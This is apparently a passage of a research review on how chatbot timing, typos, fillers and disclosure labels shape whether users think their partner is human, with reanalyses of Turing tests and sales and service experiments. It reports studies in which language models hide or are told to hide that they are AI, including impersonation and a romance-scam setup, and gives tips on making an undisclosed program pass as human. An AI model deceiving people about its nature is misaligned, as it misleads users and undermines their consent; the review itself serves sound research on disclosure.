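In an invented example, hesitation raises the average rating from 4.0 to 4.6 among people who think their partner is human and lowers it from 3.5 to 3.0 among people who think it is a machine. It also raises the share who think their partner is human from 40% to 60%.

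| Source of the change | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Believers in a human like the hesitation | 0.4 × 0.6 | +0.24 |
| Believers in a machine dislike it | 0.6 × (−0.5) | −0.30 |
| More people believe in a human | 0.2 × (4.6 − 3.0) | +0.32 |
| Observed effect | | +0.26 |

The whole rise in the average, from 3.70 to 3.96, comes from people who changed their guess about the partner's nature. With the original mix of beliefs, hesitation lowers the average by 0.06 points. An experimenter who sees only the overall rise may wrongly conclude that people like hesitation.

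The total can also be divided using the new mix of beliefs, with 60% believing in a human. Hesitation itself then adds 0.16 points and the changed guesses add 0.10. Whether hesitation itself helps therefore depends on how many people take the partner for a human, which is unknown unless the experiment measures belief. If a company announces its chatbot and nearly all its customers believe the announcement, the relevant figure is the loss of half a point among people who believe they are talking to a machine, whereas the experiment would have predicted a gain.

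Human-like behaviour can make people much more likely to think their partner is human. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), people played a game in which two partners describe abstract figures to each other. The instructions said only "partner", and people paired with the language model GPT-5 first waited for a random time, as if the system were looking for another player. Afterwards, 12% of them thought their partner was human. The share was 59% when the model was instructed to write short descriptions and use comparisons such as "leaping dancer", and 84% when the partner was a real person.

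The human-like style raises the share of people who think their partner is human from 12% to 59%. This change in belief raises the average rating by 0.47 times the gap between people who think their partner is human and people who think it is a machine. If those who think it is human rate it one point higher, the average rises by almost half a point, even if the style has no other effect. In the game, people rated the model with the human-like style as more helpful and adaptable, but it also played somewhat better, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of belief.

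### Why asking people what they believed is not enough

Researchers could ask participants whether they thought their partner was a human or a machine and analyse the two groups separately. But participants would not be randomly assigned to these groups, and the cue affects who ends up in which one.

Suppose that 100 people chat with the plain partner. Forty believe that it is human and rate it 4.5, twenty lean towards a machine and rate it 4.0, and forty feel sure that it is a machine and rate it 3.25. Now the partner hesitates, which convinces the middle twenty that it is human but changes nobody's rating. Their 4.0 is lower than the other ratings in the group they join, so the average among people who believe the partner is human falls from 4.5 to 4.33. It is higher than the other ratings in the group they leave, so the average among people who believe it is a machine falls from 3.5 to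 3.25. Hesitation therefore appears to lower ratings in both groups, although no individual rating changed.

The groups can also be too small to compare. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 94% of the people who received advice from a language model correctly judged that it was an AI, and only nine took it for a human. The model persuaded 89% of these nine and 69% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

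### A corrected typo with and without a label

A better design adds groups that are told what the partner is. Bluvstein, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this with typing errors in *Imperfectly Human*. They had 386 people watch the opening messages from Angela, a phone company's customer service agent, appear one by one. In half of the cases, Angela wrote "esle" and corrected it to "else" in the next message. Some participants were told that Angela was a new AI-powered chatbot, some that she was a new employee, and the rest only that the company was developing a chat platform. All then rated how human the agent seemed, for instance whether it would get a joke.

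| Average humanness (1–7) | No typo | Corrected typo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described as a chatbot | 2.53 | 3.25 | +0.72 |
| Described as an employee | 3.78 | 5.30 | +1.52 |
| Not described | 3.14 | 4.97 | +1.83 |

The corrected typo made even an announced chatbot seem more human, but by less than half as much as when nobody had described the agent (interaction p = 0.003).

The result for the undescribed agent fits the idea that the typo changed some people's guesses. If people who guess "chatbot" or "human" respond like people who are told so by the experimenter, and the typo changed no guesses, its effect on the undescribed agent would be between 0.72 and 1.52 points. The actual effect was 1.83. Under the same assumption about how people respond, the averages imply that about 49% took the undescribed agent for a human without the typo and 84% with it, and that this change would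 account for roughly 0.7 of the 1.83 points.

This calculation is only an illustration. The gap between 1.83 and 1.52 is smaller than its standard error, and many people may have had no firm view about the agent. In this experiment, Bluvstein and colleagues asked participants how the company had described Angela, but not what they thought she was.

In a separate experiment, Bluvstein and colleagues had 391 students chat with an undescribed agent and then say whether it was "a person" or "a chatbot". The share who chose "a person" was 4.7% when the agent made no typos, 10.0% when it left typos uncorrected and 20.3% when it corrected them. In a live chat with 518 people, the humanness rating was 4.07 for corrected typos, 3.50 for uncorrected ones and 3.45 for none. Bluvstein and colleagues argue that the correction matters because it suggests a mind that monitors what it writes and cares how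 it appears to others. However, the humanness score for the live chat included a question about whether the agent was a bot or a human, so it partly measured what people believed they were talking to.

Participants in the three-label experiment found the agent more careless when it made and corrected a typo (3.84 against 2.21), whatever they knew about its identity. The corrected typo made an undescribed agent and a human employee seem warmer, but not an announced chatbot (4.68 against 4.60). This difference between the labels was not significant. Participants also expected more help from an agent that corrected itself, and the label made no clear difference to this.

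### Typing errors from a chatbot that denies being human

Bührke, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Making Mistakes Human?*, had found the opposite for humanness. They asked 228 people to book an electric bike with one of four chatbots. Two were plain and gave instructions such as "Enter the date:". The other two were human-like, with the name Laura, emoticons, moving dots and dynamic delays. Laura said in her first message that she was not a human being. One chatbot of each kind made typing errors throughout the booking, such as "Heloo" or "hannovr", and never corrected them. The researchers took the errors from a classification of human typing errors so that they would look like a person's.

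| Average score | Plain, no errors | Plain, errors | Human-like, no errors | Human-like, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanness | 4.33 | 3.85 | 6.50 | 5.76 |
| Social presence | 1.63 | 1.80 | 3.76 | 3.13 |
| Service quality | 4.25 | 4.04 | 5.41 | 5.02 |

These scores are weighted, so readers can compare them across the four chatbots but not with ratings from other studies. The errors significantly lowered perceived humanness. They seem to have lowered social presence too, but only for the human-like chatbot (p = 0.012 for the interaction). Bührke and colleagues count this as significant, although they had tightened the threshold for that measure to 0.01 because the ratings varied much more in some groups than in others. Service quality did not change significantly.

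Participants' comments suggest why the errors did not seem human. They blamed the developers and called typing errors "a sign of unprofessionalism". Readers can attribute a typo to a hurried human only if they think a person might be typing. Laura had ruled that out, and hardly anyone would take "Enter the date:" for a person's message. So p0 and p1 were both close to zero, and the experiment measured only the effect on people who believed they were talking to a machine.

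Knowledge of the partner's identity can't be the whole explanation, however, because Angela's typo made her seem more human even to people who knew she was a chatbot. The most obvious difference between the two cases is correction. Laura's errors also recurred during a task that people had to complete, while Angela made a single typo in a greeting that people only watched. An experiment that varied the label, the number of errors and whether the agent corrected them could separate these explanations.

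Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked with Bührke, argue in *Artificial Normality* that users find minor errors more normal in a human-like agent, look less for someone or something to blame and stay more satisfied. Their two experiments generally supported this. The bike-rental data do not, since errors worsened results for the human-like chatbot at least as much as for the plain one on every measure. However, the theory concerns perceived humanness, which Laura's announcement may have reduced.

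Correcting a mistake can also help a chatbot for reasons unrelated to seeming human. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), an experiment with 120 people, a social chatbot gave false information, and then the chatbot itself, a web page or an expert chatbot corrected it. All three corrections reduced belief in the false information equally, but only self-correction left the chatbot's credibility intact. That chatbot corrected something that mattered to the user, whereas Red replaced good words with other good words. Users who understand that a program's errors were deliberate have little reason to give it credit for correcting them.

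Communication researcher Nicole Ellison, quoted in Hindi's *In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?* (2026), thinks typos can now be a sign that a real person wrote the text and took trouble over it. If many readers agree, a typo from an unidentified partner will change more guesses about whether the partner is human than it did in 2021. But any chatbot can make typos on purpose, so the sign may become less useful once people learn that chatbots do.

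### For and against withholding

Zhou and Hu argue that experiments should withhold the partner's identity because people who contact a bank or a health service online often don't know whether a program is answering. The label "chatbot" may also make participants sceptical before the first reply or lead them to look for mechanical phrases. And researchers can't test whether a cue makes people mistake a program for a person if they have already told participants that it is a program.

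Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested whether a language model could impersonate one of the researchers in chats with his own friends. Their system waited at least ten seconds before answering, then typed at 40 words per minute, taking about 25 seconds per reply. The humans took a median of 26 seconds. Six of the 20 friends later said they had suspected an AI, but none of them mentioned its timing. An experiment that told the friends they were talking to an AI could not have tested whether its timing made them suspicious.

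The realism argument applies only to services that don't identify their chatbots. Where companies do identify them, an experiment with an unidentified partner tests a situation customers rarely meet, and it may even show an effect in the wrong direction, as in the invented example.

Withholding the partner's nature also raises an ethical problem, because participants can't consent to something they don't know about. The word "partner" doesn't reveal whether it is a human or a machine, but the connection notice in *Beyond Words* suggested something false. Zhou and Hu told participants about the AI at the end of the study. To limit harm, they kept the conversations to everyday topics such as hobbies and stored the messages on a private server.

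Withholding the partner's nature is riskier when people confide in the partner. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, instructed a language model not to reveal that it was an AI, and participants trusted it more than a human operator who followed the same instructions. A debriefing can correct the belief that the partner was human, but it can't undo the conversation or the attachment. People who have learned that a partner was a program may also distrust the next study they join, which would change the beliefs later researchers want to observe.

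The timing of the debriefing also matters for the data. In the scam study, 20 of 22 participants correctly identified the AI, but only after the researchers had told them that one of their partners was an AI. Wellyanto and colleagues asked about suspicion before they revealed anything. They had a separate ethics protocol that allowed them to withhold the AI's presence until then, and a facilitator watched every chat and could stop it. They warn that the question itself may still have prompted suspicion. They also did not ask it separately about a human-only round, which would have shown how often people suspect an AI when there is none.

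Researchers can also avoid a false suggestion by saying openly that they will not reveal the partner's identity. In one of the typo experiments by Bluvstein and colleagues, 190 people chatted with research assistants after being told that the agent could be a human or a chatbot. All the agents were human, but those who made no typos scored only 3.58 out of 7 for humanness. The announcement was more honest than a fake connection time, but it gave every participant a reason to wonder about the agent, which saying nothing about the agent's identity is supposed to avoid.

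## Users who miss, doubt or guess the partner's identity

HeartBot is a chatbot that teaches women about heart attacks by text message. *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human* describes a trial in which 92 women in the United States each chatted with it once, for 13 minutes on average. The researchers had written its messages by hand, some of them sympathetic, and a program chose the replies. The researchers later asked the women whether they had texted a human or a chatbot, and 31 (34%) said a human.

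### What HeartBot's users knew

The article isn't quite consistent about what the women knew beforehand. According to its methods section, the first message gave the name HeartBot but did not explicitly say that they were talking to an AI system. According to its discussion section, the researchers had told all of them that they were interacting with a chatbot called HeartBot. Both can be true if another document, such as the consent form, used the word "chatbot".

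The women also had some hints that they were texting a chatbot, since its name ends in "Bot" and an earlier survey had asked whether they had used a chatbot in the past 30 days. But the research team contacted each woman and gave her a phone number to text, as they might have done if a nurse were replying. The trial therefore falls somewhere between disclosing the chatbot's identity and saying nothing about it.

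The question about the partner's identity came four to six weeks after the chat and allowed only two answers. Some women had probably forgotten details by then, and those with no opinion had to choose anyway. If 20 of the 92 had no idea and guessed at random, about ten of the 31 "human" answers would have been guesses.

Of the characteristics the researchers tested, only the women's ratings of how human-like the messages were predicted the mistake. Each extra point on the 7-point scale multiplied the odds of saying "human" rather than "chatbot" by 2.37 (95% CI 1.26 to 4.48). From odds of 31 to 61, one more point would raise the chance of saying "human" from 34% to about 55%, or to between 39% and 69% across the confidence interval.

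In the same survey, the women said what they thought HeartBot was and rated its humanness on a scale that included pairs such as "human-like" and "machine-like". Someone who remembered texting a person would be unlikely to choose "machine-like", so the two answers partly measure the same thing.

The evidence that nothing else mattered is also weak. The analysis estimated nine coefficients from only 31 women who had made the mistake. A common rule of thumb is about ten such cases per coefficient. Previous chatbot use had an odds ratio of 0.93, with an interval from 0.31 to 2.79, so experience could have cut the odds of a mistake by two thirds or almost tripled them. The women who thought they had texted a human did not rate the messages as significantly more effective (5.9 against 5.6 out of 7).

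### A disclosure that few people remembered

The HeartBot researchers recommend that health chatbots disclose what they are explicitly and repeatedly. An earlier experiment, reported in *Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots* (van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal, 2024), tested a much smaller notice. The researchers asked 194 people on Mechanical Turk to complain to a food delivery company about a late and incorrect pizza. The chatbot greeted half of them with "My name is Sara from Yummy to Eat" and the other half with "My name is Sara, a chatbot from Yummy to Eat". The script was otherwise the same and ended with a full refund.

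Afterwards, participants said who or what they thought had been at the other end, and later which greeting they had seen.

| Participants' answers | No disclosure (94 people) | Disclosure (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sara was a human | 26.6% | 14% |
| Sara was a chatbot, computer or AI | 67% | 81% |
| Did not know what Sara was | 6.4% | 5% |
| Remembered a greeting with "a chatbot" | 5.3% | 24% |
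| Remembered a greeting without it | 75.5% | 55% |

More than half of the people who saw the disclosure remembered a greeting without it. Most of them still knew that Sara was a machine, as did two thirds of the people who got no disclosure, so they must have worked it out from something else.

The researchers interviewed eight people before the experiment, and seven were quite sure that the chatbot Sara was not human, even without a disclosure. They mentioned that she asked for information they had already given, that her grammar was too good and that her answers came too fast. One said, "If a real person was typing it, it would take longer." For those who noticed the disclosure in a second chat, it mainly confirmed what they already thought. It also saved them effort, because they no longer felt they had to be polite or write in full sentences.

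van der Goot and colleagues conclude that the disclosure did not change whom people thought they were addressing, because the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.072). But their test compared three answers at once, including "I do not know". The share who thought Sara was human fell by 12.6 percentage points, and a comparison of that share alone gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.05, depending on the exact test. Choosing the comparison after seeing the data makes a significant result more likely, so this is not firm evidence of an effect. It is even weaker evidence that there was none, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 24 points.

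The drop is also larger than the answers to the memory question would predict. If only the 24% who remembered the disclosure had noticed it, and it had convinced all of them, the share who thought Sara was human should have fallen by about 0.24 × 26.6, or 6 points. A fall of 12.6 points would require almost half of the group to have noticed. Some people may have taken in the word "chatbot" and later forgotten that it was in the greeting, or part of the drop may have been chance. A question about exact wording can underestimate how many people a notice reached.

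The instructions also worked against the disclosure. Before the chat, both groups read that the company would assign them a "customer care representative", which sounds like a person. The disclosure group therefore got two descriptions of Sara, and the one that called her a chatbot was two words long.

### Why the ratings barely moved

The disclosure had no significant effect on social presence, which averaged 5.79 without it and 5.83 with it, or on two measures of how human Sara seemed. But the disclosure changed few people's beliefs about what Sara was, so the experiment could hardly have found an effect of belief. Van der Goot and colleagues recommend that companies disclose their chatbots, but this result is weak evidence that a chatbot won't seem colder to people who realize what it is.

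Suppose that believing in a human partner raises social presence ratings by one point on a 7-point scale, and that the disclosure affects ratings only by changing beliefs. The disclosure changed the beliefs of about one person in eight, so average ratings would differ by only 0.13 points. The standard error of that difference is 0.15 points, and detecting it reliably would take about 1,000 people in each group. The researchers planned their sample to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which would require the belief to raise ratings by about four points.

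The calculation would change if a notice could affect users' ratings without changing their beliefs about the partner's identity. An experiment with a chatbot called Sam suggests that a label can do this.

### Sam the research assistant and Chatbot D12

Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, tested whether people tell a partner more about themselves when the experimenter calls it human. Each of 22 English-speaking adults had two short chats, in random order. The experimenters introduced one partner as a human research assistant named Sam and the other as "Chatbot D12". Both partners were the same chatbot, using the same script, which asked about topics such as health, work, social life and personal goals.

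People wrote longer answers to Sam and felt that they had told Sam more. They also found Sam more comforting and rated Sam higher on agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel), two standard dimensions of having a mind. However, they rated Chatbot D12 as friendlier and used more emotional language with it. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly.

According to *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025), most participants suspected that both partners were chatbots. The article's abstract nevertheless describes the chat with Sam as held under a "false belief" in a human partner. The experimenters controlled what participants were told about each partner's identity, but few participants seem to have fully believed it.

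Guy Laban, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects were not dramatic in size. When 22 people each meet both partners, an ordinary paired test finds a significant difference only if the average gap is at least 0.44 times the standard deviation of the individual gaps. The significant differences in this sample were therefore probably moderate or larger by conventional standards, but the true differences may well be smaller, as is usual with small studies.

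### What a label does when people doubt it

In Laban's explanation, which is close to social response theory, the introduction itself triggers social responses, even in people who know a program is answering.

But the two partners also differed in a human-like cue, because "Sam" is a person's name and "D12" sounds like a part number. The experimenters also gave Sam a job as a research assistant, and people may write fuller answers for a research assistant because they think the research needs them. An experiment that called the partner "Sam" in both chats, and changed only whether Sam was a human or a chatbot, would remove these differences.

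Doubt also comes in degrees. Someone who thinks Sam is probably a program, but isn't certain, has a reason to answer properly in case a person is reading. A few believers can also move the average by themselves. In an invented example, 18 people write 100 words to each partner, while four who believe Sam is a person write 155 words to Sam and 100 to D12. The average answer is then ten words longer to Sam than to D12, although the label had no effect on the 18 who doubted it.

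The timing of the doubts also matters. Both partners followed the same script, so people who met Sam second had good reason to notice the resemblance. Those who met Sam first may have believed Sam was human during that chat and changed their minds during the second. If the researchers asked only at the end, both groups would have reported the same suspicion.

The higher ratings for Sam's mind do not require belief either. Readers can say that a character in a novel is afraid without thinking the character exists, and participants may likewise have been rating the character the experimenters described.

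A much larger study, *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), also found that the label matters. In two experiments, 492 people exchanged answers to questions designed to make strangers feel close quickly. Some got answers that other people had written in advance, and others got answers from a language model. When the questions were personal, the model's answers created more closeness than the real people's did, but only if they were labelled as human. This advantage apparently arose because the model revealed more about itself.

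### Judges who know the partner may be a machine

In a Turing test, a judge chats with a partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. The experimenter tells the judge that both are possible but not which one the partner is, so the experiment measures the judge's belief. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran such a test with 500 people. About 400 of them were judges, and each chatted for up to five minutes with one partner. The partner was another participant, the language model GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, or ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

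A language model can write a short message almost at once, which would give it away. The experimenters therefore delayed every message from a program:

delay in seconds = 1 + 0.3 × characters in the reply + 0.03 × characters in the judge's message + a random "thinking time"

The second term simulates typing and the third simulates reading, and both rates vary a little at random. A 25-character reply to a 40-character question takes 1 + 7.5 + 1.2 = 9.7 seconds, plus the thinking time. At 0.3 seconds per character, the program types about 40 words a minute, the speed Wellyanto and colleagues later gave their program that impersonated a researcher.

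The experimenters removed two other clues to the partner's identity. A typing animation appeared two to five seconds into each wait for a message, whether the partner was a program or a human, and even if the human had not started typing. Before the chat, judges paired with a program waited for the average time that the last five judges paired with a human had waited.

The judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%. They took the real humans for humans in only 67%. ELIZA's messages had the same kind of delay as GPT-4's, so human-like timing did little to make a program seem human when its replies made no sense. Judges who said they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting the machines.

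*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) used a harder version of the test. Each judge chatted with a human and a program at the same time and decided which was the human, so a program that judges could not tell from a person would be picked as the human half the time. The programs' delays followed the same formula.

| Program | Share of games in which judges picked it as the human |
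|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

The figures for the two models with a persona also appear in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, and those for the other programs come from PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. GPT-4.5 with a persona did better than the real people it competed with. The persona instructions doubled its score. The timing formula stayed the same, but the instructions may have changed the timing indirectly. The persona in the 2024 test wrote very short messages, and a formula that adds 0.3 seconds per character sends short messages quickly.

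Machines are easier to recognise when they speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time. They recognised 84% of the dialogues between a human and a machine, but only 70% of those between two humans. About three in ten judgements of real people were wrong, as in the text tests.

### How often judges cited timing

Reply speed was a minor reason for judges' verdicts in both the 2024 and 2025 tests. In 2024, about 43% of the reasons judges gave concerned style, such as spelling or tone, 24% concerned social and emotional qualities such as humour, and 10% concerned knowledge and reasoning. At most 23% concerned anything else, including reply speed, awareness of the time of day and plain hunches. In 2025, 23% of the reasons concerned the way the partner interacted, and reply speed was only one of four kinds of reason in that group.

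These counts are rough. Two people sorted the reasons in the 2024 test, and only about half of their labels matched for games they both sorted. Judges may also not know what influenced them. The experimenters deliberately made timing a poor clue, so its low share does not show that timing matters little in ordinary chats. If GPT-4 had answered within a second, far more judges would probably have mentioned timing.

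Judges who did rely on timing could draw opposite conclusions from it. One was completely certain that GPT-4 was human because it "took a while" to look up Addis Ababa. Another was completely certain that a human partner was an AI, partly because of the "long time for responses". The coding scheme for judges' reasons lists both slow and fast replies as grounds for either verdict.

### Timing as evidence and as a social signal

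A pause can act as a social signal, changing how the partner comes across, or as evidence, changing the user's guess about what the partner is. Social response theory concerns the first effect. The Karlsruhe experiments could measure that effect fairly cleanly because the researchers had told all participants that the partner was a chatbot, which left them little to guess.

How much a customer can learn from a pause depends on how often humans and chatbots pause for that long. Suppose employees handle half of a company's chats and take ten seconds or more over 60% of their replies, while a chatbot handles the other half and takes that long over 20%. Out of 100 replies, 30 are slow ones from employees and ten are slow ones from the chatbot, so a customer who gets a slow reply can be 75% sure that it came from a person. If the company then slows its chatbot until 60% of its replies take ten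 seconds or more, a slow reply is equally likely to come from either. Customers who still go by their old experience will overestimate the chance that a slow reply came from a person.

An instant reply is much stronger evidence of the partner's identity than a slow one. Nobody can read a message and type an answer in a third of a second, so a reply that fast almost certainly comes from a program, while a slow reply could come from either a person or a program. This fits the interviews about Sara, in which users recognized the chatbot by its speed.

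On a video call, slow replies rather than fast ones suggest a machine, because people usually answer each other almost immediately when they speak. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people talked on video to an AI system that the researchers had not announced. One person who recognised it within ten seconds explained that "it was super laggy". A designer who wants an undisclosed program to pass for a person must therefore slow its replies in a text chat and speed them up on a call.

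A delay that irritates people who know they are talking to a chatbot can convince others that they are talking to a person. The programs in the Turing tests had a delay per character six times as long as the one that most students in the Delft pre-test found too slow for a chatbot. The comparison is loose, because the programs' messages were much shorter.

### Asking people what they believed

Asking people what they believed their partner was can itself create doubt, as Wellyanto and colleagues warned. Asking before they rate warmth or social presence can change those ratings, so it is better to ask after the last rating and before the researchers reveal what the partner was.

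Two of the studies asked later than that. The HeartBot researchers waited weeks, so memory affected the answers. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, participants learned that they had been talking to an AI before they were asked how long it had taken them to realise. They could answer that they had not realised, but people who have just learned the truth may wrongly remember having suspected it all along.

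Earlier questions can influence whether people say they believed the partner was human. Questionnaires often ask people to rate the partner between "humanlike" and "machinelike", as the one about Sara did before it asked who had been at the other end. That scale suggests that the partner might be a machine. Researchers can avoid the problem by splitting the sample at random, so that one group answers only the question about belief, straight after the chat, and the other gives only the ratings. This shows how many people believed in a human with each version of the chatbot, without influencing the ratings. It does not show how believers and doubters rated the partner, so a study that needs both answers from the same people can instead vary the order of the questions and check whether it affects the answers.

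The wording of the question also affects the answers. Van der Goot and colleagues asked "who or what" had been at the other end, which mentions neither a human nor a machine. Interviewees answered in their own words, and the researchers used those answers to write the options for the experiment. An open question works best first, because a list of options suggests that the partner could have been a machine. But people who do not mention a machine may have thought of one and found it unimportant.

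A closed question can follow, with a "don't know" option. It should also ask how sure people are. Jones and Bergen had judges rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and those who took GPT-4 for a human were 73% confident on average. Using the same scale after each chat with Sam or D12 would have separated people who were certain that Sam was a program from those who had doubts, and shown whether the certain ones still wrote more to Sam.

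The share of chatbot users who suspect a machine also needs to be compared with the share among people who talked to a human, because judges in the 2024 Turing test mistook a third of the real humans for machines. If a third of a chatbot's users suspect a machine, people chatting with a human employee may be just as suspicious.

A question about the disclosure should come last, because its answer options contain the word "chatbot". It cannot replace the question about belief, since far more people knew Sara was a machine than remembered the disclosure.

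Observing users' behaviour is a poor substitute for asking them what they think they are talking to, though it seems less intrusive. Seitz looked for greetings and thanks in chat logs as signs that people were treating a chatbot as a person. The interviewees kept calling Sara "she" after the disclosure, and one said "she was just doing her job". People who talk this way may still know that they are talking to a machine.

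## Disclosure and human-like cues in sales and charity appeals

Shops and charities care about people's behaviour itself, even though it is a poor guide to what people believe about a chatbot. Someone who rates a chatbot as warm may still buy nothing from it, so a few researchers have tested disclosure and human-like cues on real sales calls, deals over used clothes and donations.

### Announcing the machine in a sales call

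Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, worked with a financial services company that sells by phone. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a call from a chatbot or a human worker, both following a tightly structured script. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were machines sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

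Announcing that the seller was a chatbot cut its sales by 79.7%, although it followed the same script as the unannounced one. The unannounced chatbot sold four times as much as inexperienced workers, so the announced one sold only about 80% as much as they did (0.203 × 4 ≈ 0.8).

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They also thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, and Luo and colleagues attribute the lost sales to these perceptions. Customers may also have bought less simply because they felt less need to be polite. People often stay on the line with a salesperson out of politeness, and the users van der Goot and colleagues interviewed felt no need to be polite to a chatbot. Luo and colleagues checked that hang-ups could not explain the result, but a customer can also cut a call short without hanging up at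 once.

Luo told Temple University's Fox School, in *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot*, that sales fall by nearly 80% if the company discloses the chatbot or if the customer realises what it is. The experiment supports only the claim about disclosure, because it varied what customers were told, not what they worked out for themselves.

### Disclosing later

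Luo and colleagues also varied the timing of disclosure. According to RTInsights' *Credible Chatbots Outperform Humans*, they told some customers about the chatbot at the start, some after the conversation, some after a purchase, and some never. Late disclosure reduced the loss of sales, which is unsurprising for customers who had already bought when they were told. Schanke, Burtch and Ray misreport the finding, citing it as evidence that customers react worse to delayed disclosure than to early disclosure.

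Even a late disclosure can reduce trust in a company. In *Trust me, I'm a bot*, Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt (2021) asked people to imagine moving house and contacting their energy supplier through an online chat, where an agent called Leon answered. At the end of the chat, half of the participants learned that Leon was a chatbot, and the others read only that they could close the window.

The first experiment, with 201 people, varied how much was at stake. Some participants read that failing to transfer their contract would put them on a much more expensive tariff. The second experiment, with 197 people, varied whether Leon managed to transfer the contract. Participants then rated their trust in Leon.

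| Average trust (1–7) | Not disclosed | Disclosed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Little at stake, request solved | 6.33 | 6.26 |
| Much at stake, request solved | 6.56 | 6.10 |
| Second experiment, request solved | 6.28 | 6.27 |
| Second experiment, request not solved | 3.55 | 4.06 |

Disclosure lowered trust by almost half a point when the stakes were high and made no difference when they were low. When Leon failed, disclosure raised trust by half a point. Mozafari and colleagues estimate that the loss of trust slightly reduced people's willingness to remain customers, and that the gain slightly increased it.

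The ratings for each aspect of trust help explain the gain. After a failure, people who learned that Leon was a chatbot rated him about 0.8 points higher on honesty and on good intentions, but no higher on competence. Mozafari and colleagues argue that the disclosure gives customers a reason for the failure. Disclosure may therefore help more after a disappointing chat than after a successful one. But these participants were told right after the failure, and a notice at the start of the chat might not have the same effect.

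The evidence that the effect depends on the situation is weaker than the table suggests. The experiments found a significant effect of disclosure in two situations and none in the other two, but they don't firmly show that the effects differ. The differences between high and low stakes (p = 0.085) and between failure and success (p = 0.104) were not significant. Many participants had also guessed that Leon was a chatbot without being told. On a scale from 1 (chatbot) to 7 (human), those who got no disclosure rated Leon 3.02 on average in the first experiment and 2.68 in the second. Disclosure lowered these averages only to 1.83 and 2.14. Customers who firmly believed Leon was human might have reacted more strongly.

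Mozafari and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. Programs were better than people at getting human players to cooperate, but lost this advantage when the players learned they were playing with a program.

### Saying "um" after a disclosure

Companies that disclose their chatbots, whether by choice or because they must, may hope to offset the effects of disclosure with human-like cues. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, tested this with 11,000 truck drivers in China. YunYou Freight, a platform that matches drivers with loads, used a voice chatbot to phone drivers and offer them work.

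Each driver got one of six versions of the call. In the control version, the chatbot greeted the driver, introduced itself as a dispatcher and asked about a route. Another version disclosed in the greeting that the caller was an AI customer service agent. Three versions had no disclosure but made the speech more human-like by adding interjections such as "well" and "super", fillers such as "that, uh", or both. The last version combined the disclosure with interjections and fillers. In it, a driver might hear, "Are you still running recently, that, uh… from Jinan to Taiyuan?"

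Four of the six versions provide the comparison needed for this question, with the cue alone, the disclosure alone, both, or neither. The table shows the estimates from the online appendix by Xu and colleagues, in percentage-point changes from the control version.

| Change from the control call | Disclosure only | Human-like speech only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver responded | −11.1 | +7.3 | +1.8 |
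| Driver showed interest in the load | +0.8 | +13.3 | +15.0 |

Roughly 85% of drivers responded to the control call, and the disclosure cut this to about 74%. Drivers could hear the disclosure only after picking up, so "responded" presumably means they talked to the chatbot instead of hanging up. With human-like speech, the disclosure lowered the response rate by only 5.5 points (7.3 minus 1.8).

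Human-like speech had a larger effect with the disclosure when measured in percentage points, but practically the same effect when measured in odds. It raised the response rate by 7.3 percentage points without the disclosure and by 12.9 with it. But about 92% of drivers responded to the human-like call without a disclosure, which left little room for a larger gain. The odds of responding, meaning the number of drivers who respond for each one who does not, allow for this ceiling. Human-like speech multiplied the odds by about 2.2 without the disclosure and 2.3 with it.

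The results for interest in the load have no such ceiling, because only about a third of drivers in the control group showed any. Human-like speech added 13.3 percentage points without the disclosure and 14.2 with it. With about 1,800 drivers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between these two effects runs from roughly −4 to +5 points. This rules out even fairly modest interactions between cue and label, at least for this cue and this audience, whereas the shoe-shop study by Lew and Walther could rule out only very large ones. The result fits social response theory.

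The disclosure by itself also had no noticeable effect on interest. Fewer drivers talked to the chatbot when it disclosed that it was one, but about as many in total were interested in the load, which suggests that most of the drivers who dropped out would have declined anyway. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a relative fall in interest of more than about 7%, whereas Luo and colleagues found an 80% fall in purchases.

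Several things could explain the contrast. A load is worth the same to a driver whoever mentions it, while someone buying a financial product depends on the seller's knowledge. The chatbot also left the negotiation to people, telling drivers that someone would discuss the price later. And the disclosure was somewhat unclear, because the chatbot called itself an AI agent in one sentence and "the dispatcher" in the next. Drivers who missed the first sentence, or thought a colleague had taken over, may have believed they were talking to a person.

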